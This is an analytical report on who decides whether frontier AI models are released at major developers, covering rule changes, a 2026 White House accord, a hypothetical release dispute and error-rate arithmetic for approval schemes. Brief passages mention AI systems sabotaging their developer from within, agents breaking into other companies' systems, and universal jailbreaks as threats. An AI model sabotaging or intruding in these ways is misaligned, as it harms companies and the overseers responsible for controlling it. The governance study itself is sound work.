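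Seven officers and groups, including the SAG, the Head of Preparedness, the General Counsel and executive leadership, can propose changes to OpenAI's compliance document. The legal department determines which updates are needed to keep the document adequate. OpenAI calls the relevant section "Update and approval process" but doesn't identify who approves updates. Material updates go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish company's board "for oversight". OpenAI doesn't say whether these bodies see an update before it takes effect, or who decides whether it is material.

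A company can also loosen its rules without formally amending them, as Google DeepMind can by adjusting an alert threshold.

### How Anthropic has used its power to change the rules

Anthropic publishes a changelog and has posted marked-up comparisons of several versions, which makes its changes easier to follow. Many of those changes loosened a requirement, some around the time it would have mattered.

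Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and in October it extended the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, because the tight schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. But doubling the interval went well beyond what a three-day delay required.

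The May 2025 change had higher stakes. The ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how well Anthropic must protect certain models against theft. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff recruited or coerced by a very capable government. In what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state.

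Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two threats the standard was meant to address. In its scenario for chemical and biological weapons, the danger was that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to cause this than a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any request. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't change the risk much. In its scenario for automated research, the danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't usually depend on anyone stealing a model.

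The first argument is weaker. A single employee who stole a model and put it online could give a very large number of people a copy without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely, but a security standard usually has to cover some unlikely events because they would do so much harm.

The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, activating its ASL-3 protections later the same month. It didn't say whether its security would have satisfied the old wording. If not, the company changed a rule it was about to break; otherwise, it had little need to hurry. Outsiders can at least raise this objection because Anthropic published the change and its reasons.

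### The February 2026 rewrite

The February 2026 rewrite was much more open about giving up a constraint. Anthropic argued against pausing unilaterally, and on that basis dropped its promise to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did.

The obvious objection is that this removes the main reason to have such a policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, says one original goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company may not train a more dangerous model until certain protections are ready, it has an urgent reason to build them. But this pressure works only if the company expects to keep the rule when the protections are late. Staff who have seen the company replace the rule may assume it will do so again.

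GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Both points seem right. A promise that a company privately expects to break may be worse than no promise, because outsiders rely on it. But the first company to withdraw such a promise makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

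The rewrite seems to have introduced the requirement that the board and the Trust approve marginal-risk arguments, since the changelog doesn't list it among the later changes. In effect, Anthropic replaced a fixed limit with a requirement to get permission from more people, and whether that is a fair exchange depends on how willing they are to refuse.

The rewrite also moved some concrete goals into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's plans for better security and other protections. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust but doesn't require either to approve changes. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. That principle is right, and it would be more useful if Anthropic also applied it to the policy itself.

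Later changes have been more mixed. Anthropic increased the Trust's powers in April 2026, and in July it cut the number of employees who receive a fully unredacted Risk Report. The same procedure can be used to weaken a policy or improve it, so the aim shouldn't be to prevent all changes. A company could instead publish a proposed change some weeks before it takes effect, to give staff and outsiders time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

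### The board clause of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on controlling advanced AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The one-page text describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

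Each company agrees to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee receives reports from the people who operate the controls and from internal and outside auditors. It must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The accord demands more than general oversight in that it has companies send reports to their committees and makes the committees responsible for getting problems fixed, whereas OpenAI's framework lets its committee ask for information. But the accord doesn't give the committees the power to approve or stop a release. If an auditor found a serious flaw the day before a launch, the committee would have to make sure that someone fixed it, but the fix could come after the launch.

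The companies can also ignore the accord without legal consequences. Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance.

Some signatories have more work to do than others. OpenAI already has a suitable committee on paper, provided its members are independent. Anthropic's Trust may be more independent than most board committees, but it isn't a board committee, so Anthropic would still need to designate one. Google's AGI Futures Council includes managers, so it doesn't qualify either. The accord could make the biggest difference at xAI, whose framework doesn't mention a board.

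As of early December 2026, no company is known to have changed its framework to match the accord, and the latest confirmed version of every dated framework is older than the accord. Companies may not need to change their frameworks, since a board can set up a committee by passing a resolution. But unless a company publishes its committee's powers, outsiders won't know whether the committee can do more than read reports.

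The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which reports on a White House statement of 3 December. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired in late December may have little to report by then. The committee will meet to review whether the company is complying with the accord, so it won't necessarily discuss any particular model.

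## Does it matter whether one person, two officers or a council decides?

It matters, mainly because it determines who can refuse. If two people must approve a release, they'll let through fewer unsafe models than one person would, but also hold back more safe ones. Much of the safety benefit disappears if both rely on the same evidence, or if one has the power to replace the other.

### One model under seven sets of rules

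A hypothetical company has just trained a model called Heron. Its testers can't rule out that Heron has reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. The head of safety thinks users could easily get around the filters. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough and wants to release Heron to the public on Friday. Nobody argues that rival models are just as dangerous, so the special rules for marginal risk don't apply.

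| Company | Whose approval Heron needs | Who might be bypassed or overruled | Who may find out only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) if the release follows from a Risk Report; explicitly only the RSO between reports | The head of safety, unless that person is the RSO | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
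| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function", if Heron counts as having reached the threshold | Any council that only advises | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers or their delegates, if staff rate Heron high or critical | An officer who disagrees, if one approval is enough | Probably the board |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership", if a test result exceeds the threshold | The Chief Security Officer, if one approval is enough | Not stated |
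| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The Director of Alignment and Risk | Probably the board |
| xAI | Someone, but xAI doesn't say who | The risk owner | Not stated |

The chief executive could most easily release Heron at OpenAI, where she could reject the SAG's advice or decide before the group finished its review. At Anthropic she would have to persuade the RSO. If the head of safety were the RSO, Heron would probably stay inside the company. If someone else were, the chief executive and the RSO could release it despite the head of safety's objections.

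The other five companies don't give the chief executive a formal vote. At Meta, for example, the chief executive would need the Chief AI Officer to approve a release. The officer might find it hard to refuse the boss, but under Meta's rules a refusal would block the release.

How a developer handles unclear test results could matter more than the number of approvers. At Amazon, a result that neither confirms nor rules out that a model has crossed the threshold might never reach senior leadership. Meta was more cautious with Muse Spark, rating it high on similarly unclear evidence.

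At OpenAI, the head of safety could try to persuade the SAG to treat Heron as having reached the High threshold. The SAG did this for one of the GPT-5 models, according to the summary of OpenAI's system card in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If the SAG agreed, the chief executive could still release Heron, but she would be doing so despite a formal finding.

A company may also be reluctant to make such a finding. GovAI relays Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged such findings, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have led to very costly protections or even a pause. The incentive is similar when a finding means that one more person has to approve the release.

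The head of safety might have more power through Heron's risk rating than through the release decision, because Microsoft and Meta would not release Heron while its rating stayed high. The chief executive's simplest response would be to have someone else rate Heron.

If the chief executive overruled the head of safety and approved a release, the head of safety could still go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That protection would probably do little to stop a release that was only days away.

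### The case for each arrangement

A single decision-maker can act within hours, and it should be clear who approved a release that goes badly. Speed is more useful for stopping a model than for releasing one, because a launch can usually wait a week, but a developer whose agents are breaking into another company's systems has to act before a meeting can be held. One exception is a model that could help defenders fix a security flaw before criminals find it.

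Accountability also depends on outsiders knowing who made the decision, and OpenAI doesn't promise to announce whom its chief executive has designated to decide. The bigger problem with a single decision-maker is that no one else is required to catch that person's mistakes. A chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, so those mistakes may tend to favour release.

Requiring two officers to agree deals with part of this problem. If one objects, a new model stays unreleased while the other answers the objection, improves the safeguards or waits.

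Requiring two officers to approve a decision may add little scrutiny. If the chief executive chooses the second officer, she can choose someone who usually agrees with her. Even two independent-minded officers may each check the evidence less carefully because they expect the other to do it.

A second approver from outside management would be harder for the chief executive to control. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, with relatively little burden. Naver, a South Korean internet company, provides a precedent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies by the nonprofit SaferAI, quotes a Naver rule under which the board or its risk committee makes the final decisions.

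A council pools expertise and outlasts any one member. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) attribute the appeal of committees to people's reluctance to leave important questions to any single individual. They also note that committees take up many hours.

The main objection to a council is that it can obscure who is responsible for a decision. If five people approve a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, each can say they relied on the others. A company can reduce this problem by naming the members and recording their votes. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, at least identifies the four posts on its Frontier AI Governance Board, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Google DeepMind doesn't say who belongs to its "governance function", so outsiders can't tell who shares responsibility for its decisions.

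The EU's Code of Practice allows for one decision-maker, two or a larger group, without ranking them. Under the Code, companies are asked to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level and to have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee the process.

### How one person's mistakes combine with another's

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, offer a way to compare these arrangements. People who judge projects accept some bad ones and reject some good ones, and how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how often it makes each kind of mistake.

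At one extreme is a "hierarchy", in which a project goes ahead only if each person in a chain approves it. At the other is a "polyarchy", in which anyone can approve a project alone, so one person may approve a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

The same reasoning applies to AI releases. Suppose each approver wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

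If two people must both approve, an unsafe model gets through only when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. But either person can also wrongly refuse a safe model. Both approve it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they hold it back 19% of the time.

The approvers' mistakes probably won't be independent, because a test that misses a dangerous ability will mislead everyone who relies on it. A simple way to represent a correlation of 0.5 is to assume that the approvers decide as if they were one person half the time and independently the other half. Two approvers then pass an unsafe model with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12%, three times the 4% rate when their mistakes are fully independent.

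The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements.

| Who must approve | Unsafe models released, independent mistakes | Unsafe models released, correlation of 0.5 | Safe models refused, independent mistakes | Safe models refused, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two people | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Both of two people | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
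| A majority of five | 6% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% | 41% | 25% |

Microsoft and Amazon don't say how many approvals they need, and the second row shows why this matters. If any one of several executives can approve a release, adding executives makes the process less safe, because someone who wants to release a model has more people to ask.

If its members judge independently, a five-member council that decides by majority catches almost as many unsafe models as two people who must both approve a release, and it rarely refuses a safe one. If the members' mistakes are correlated, the council still refuses fewer safe models than one person would, but it releases 13% of the unsafe ones.

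The voting rule matters as much as the size of the council. If all five members must agree to approve a model and their mistakes are independent, they approve almost no unsafe models, but they also refuse 41% of safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz treat both the required level of consensus and the committee's size as choices for the organisation. Google DeepMind has never published a voting rule for its councils, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table would apply to them.

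### When is a second approver worth having?

The answer depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models that reach the final decision are unsafe, and one person would, on average, release 10 of those and refuse 95 of the safe ones. Two people who judge independently and must both approve a release would release only 2 unsafe models but refuse about 180 safe ones.

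The second approver therefore prevents 8 unsafe releases and holds back about 85 additional safe models. This is worthwhile if one unsafe release does more harm than about 11 mistaken refusals. The threshold would be higher if unsafe models were rarer. The disasters that safety frameworks deal with would probably do much more than 11 times the harm of a mistaken refusal, especially as a refusal often means a few weeks' delay.

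A correlation of 0.5 between the two approvers' mistakes halves both effects. The second approver then prevents 4 unsafe releases and holds back about 43 more safe models, so the ratio is still about 11 to 1. Correlated mistakes make a second approver less useful, but they don't change whether one is worth having. If the two people always made the same mistakes, the second would have no effect.

### Why real approvers do worse than the theory suggests

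Approvers at a frontier developer mostly see the same evidence. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer read the same Risk Report, and members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read the same Capabilities Report. If the testers failed to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, adding more readers won't help much. Giving one approver separate evidence, such as results from an outside evaluator who ran different tests, would help more.

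One approver may also appoint or manage the other. The 1986 theory leaves this out. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) list managers choosing other managers as a possible extension in an earlier version of the paper.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. One reason is that a very capable person at the top greatly improves the choice of managers. A poor one can presumably do just as much damage.

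If Anthropic's chief executive chooses the RSO, a reckless chief executive could choose someone who never objects, and joint approval would then provide little protection. A careful one might choose someone even more careful, but the company would have less need for joint approval in that case.

In the terms of the theory, OpenAI has one decision-maker, however many people sit on the SAG, because the chief executive can overrule the group's advice. Good advice can still reduce the chief executive's mistakes, for example if it halved the chance of releasing an unsafe model from 20% to 10%. But that would depend on her willingness to listen, and in Heron's case she has already made up her mind.

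The theory also assumes that people's mistakes are honest. A chief executive who is determined to release Heron will vote yes whatever the evidence. If Heron is unsafe, requiring two approvals gives the same protection as asking the other officer alone, so the chance of release rises from 4% to 20%. If one member of a council of five always votes yes, a majority needs only two of the other four, and the chance that an unsafe model gets through rises from 6% to 18%.

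A refusal is rarely final, because the company can revise its safety case and ask again. If two independent approvers together have a 4% chance of passing an unsafe model on each attempt, and they judge it afresh each time, the chance that they pass it at least once in five attempts is about 18%. Asking again is reasonable if staff have improved the safeguards, but if they have only improved the argument, they may just be waiting for the approvers to make a mistake. Approvers could guard against this by asking what has changed in the model or its safeguards since they last refused.

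### How outside assessors rate the companies

The two main sets of ratings reward companies for saying who decides, but they don't test which arrangement makes the fewest mistakes. The first comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their criteria for decision-making ask whether a company has:

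- people who own particular risks;
- a management committee for risk;
- clear rules for go/no-go decisions;
- procedures for escalating problems.

The second comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. One area, safety frameworks, covers how companies identify, measure, reduce and govern risks. Decision-making is a small part of that grade, and the experts could weigh the parts as they liked.

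The first two columns of scores below come from the SaferAI study, and the last comes from the *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Go/no-go rules | Risk governance as a whole | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 75% | 35% | C+ |
| Microsoft | 75% | 24% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 75% | 22% | Not graded |
| xAI | 10% | 16% | D |
| Meta | 75% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Not confirmed | 11% | C |

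The SaferAI study's discussion section gives slightly different totals for risk governance at four of these companies, such as 39% for OpenAI, but the ranking is the same.

Five companies score 75% for their go/no-go rules, including OpenAI, which has a single decision-maker, and Amazon, which doesn't define the "senior leadership" that decides. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company describes a process, not how good it is. Even on that basis, 75% seems generous to Amazon. Microsoft also gets 75% for having designated risk owners, though it doesn't define who its "Executive Officers" are.

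Stelling and colleagues' other scores are more useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI gets 90% for having an advisory committee, because of the SAG, but only 50% for having someone who can challenge management. They note that Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Anthropic gets 75% for having an executive risk officer and 25% on the ability to challenge management.

They find it unclear whether Anthropic's RSO belongs to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges those who make them. This is a weakness of joint approval, because an RSO who helps make a decision is badly placed to criticise it afterwards. Anthropic may therefore also need someone to challenge both officers.

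The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* recommends that OpenAI remove Leadership's power to override the SAG. Releases would then need the SAG's approval as well as Leadership's, which could prevent many unsafe ones. But Leadership would still appoint the SAG's members and Chair, so OpenAI would have to change that too to make the check independent.

The institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and undergo an independent audit. It says it is unclear which internal body can stop a release independently of the company's executives. One of its experts called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI has not defined who has the authority to make decisions about them.

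The assessors disagree most about Meta. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called decision-making authority at Meta unclear, whereas the SaferAI study gave Meta 75% for its go/no-go rules. Both assessed Meta's older framework, and neither assessment fits the current rules. The older framework seems to have left the decision to an unnamed leadership team. The institute's criticism seems fairer, because a rule isn't very clear if readers can't tell who applies it.

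Several other ratings are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the August 2025 version of xAI's, and they finished before Microsoft's February 2026 revision. The 2026 index is more recent, but it used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and the same August 2025 version of xAI's framework. Its low rating of decision-making at xAI probably still holds, because the June 2026 version doesn't name a decision-maker either.

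The index's summaries of who decides also differ from the developers' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic's chief executive makes the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and mentions the RSO's approval separately. This is probably a slip, because both version 2.2 and version 3.4 give that determination to the two officers together. For Google DeepMind, the institute lists the three councils from version 2.0 alongside the current rules, which no longer mention them.

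*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of frameworks, describes what the policies contain but doesn't score them, so it can't settle these disagreements.
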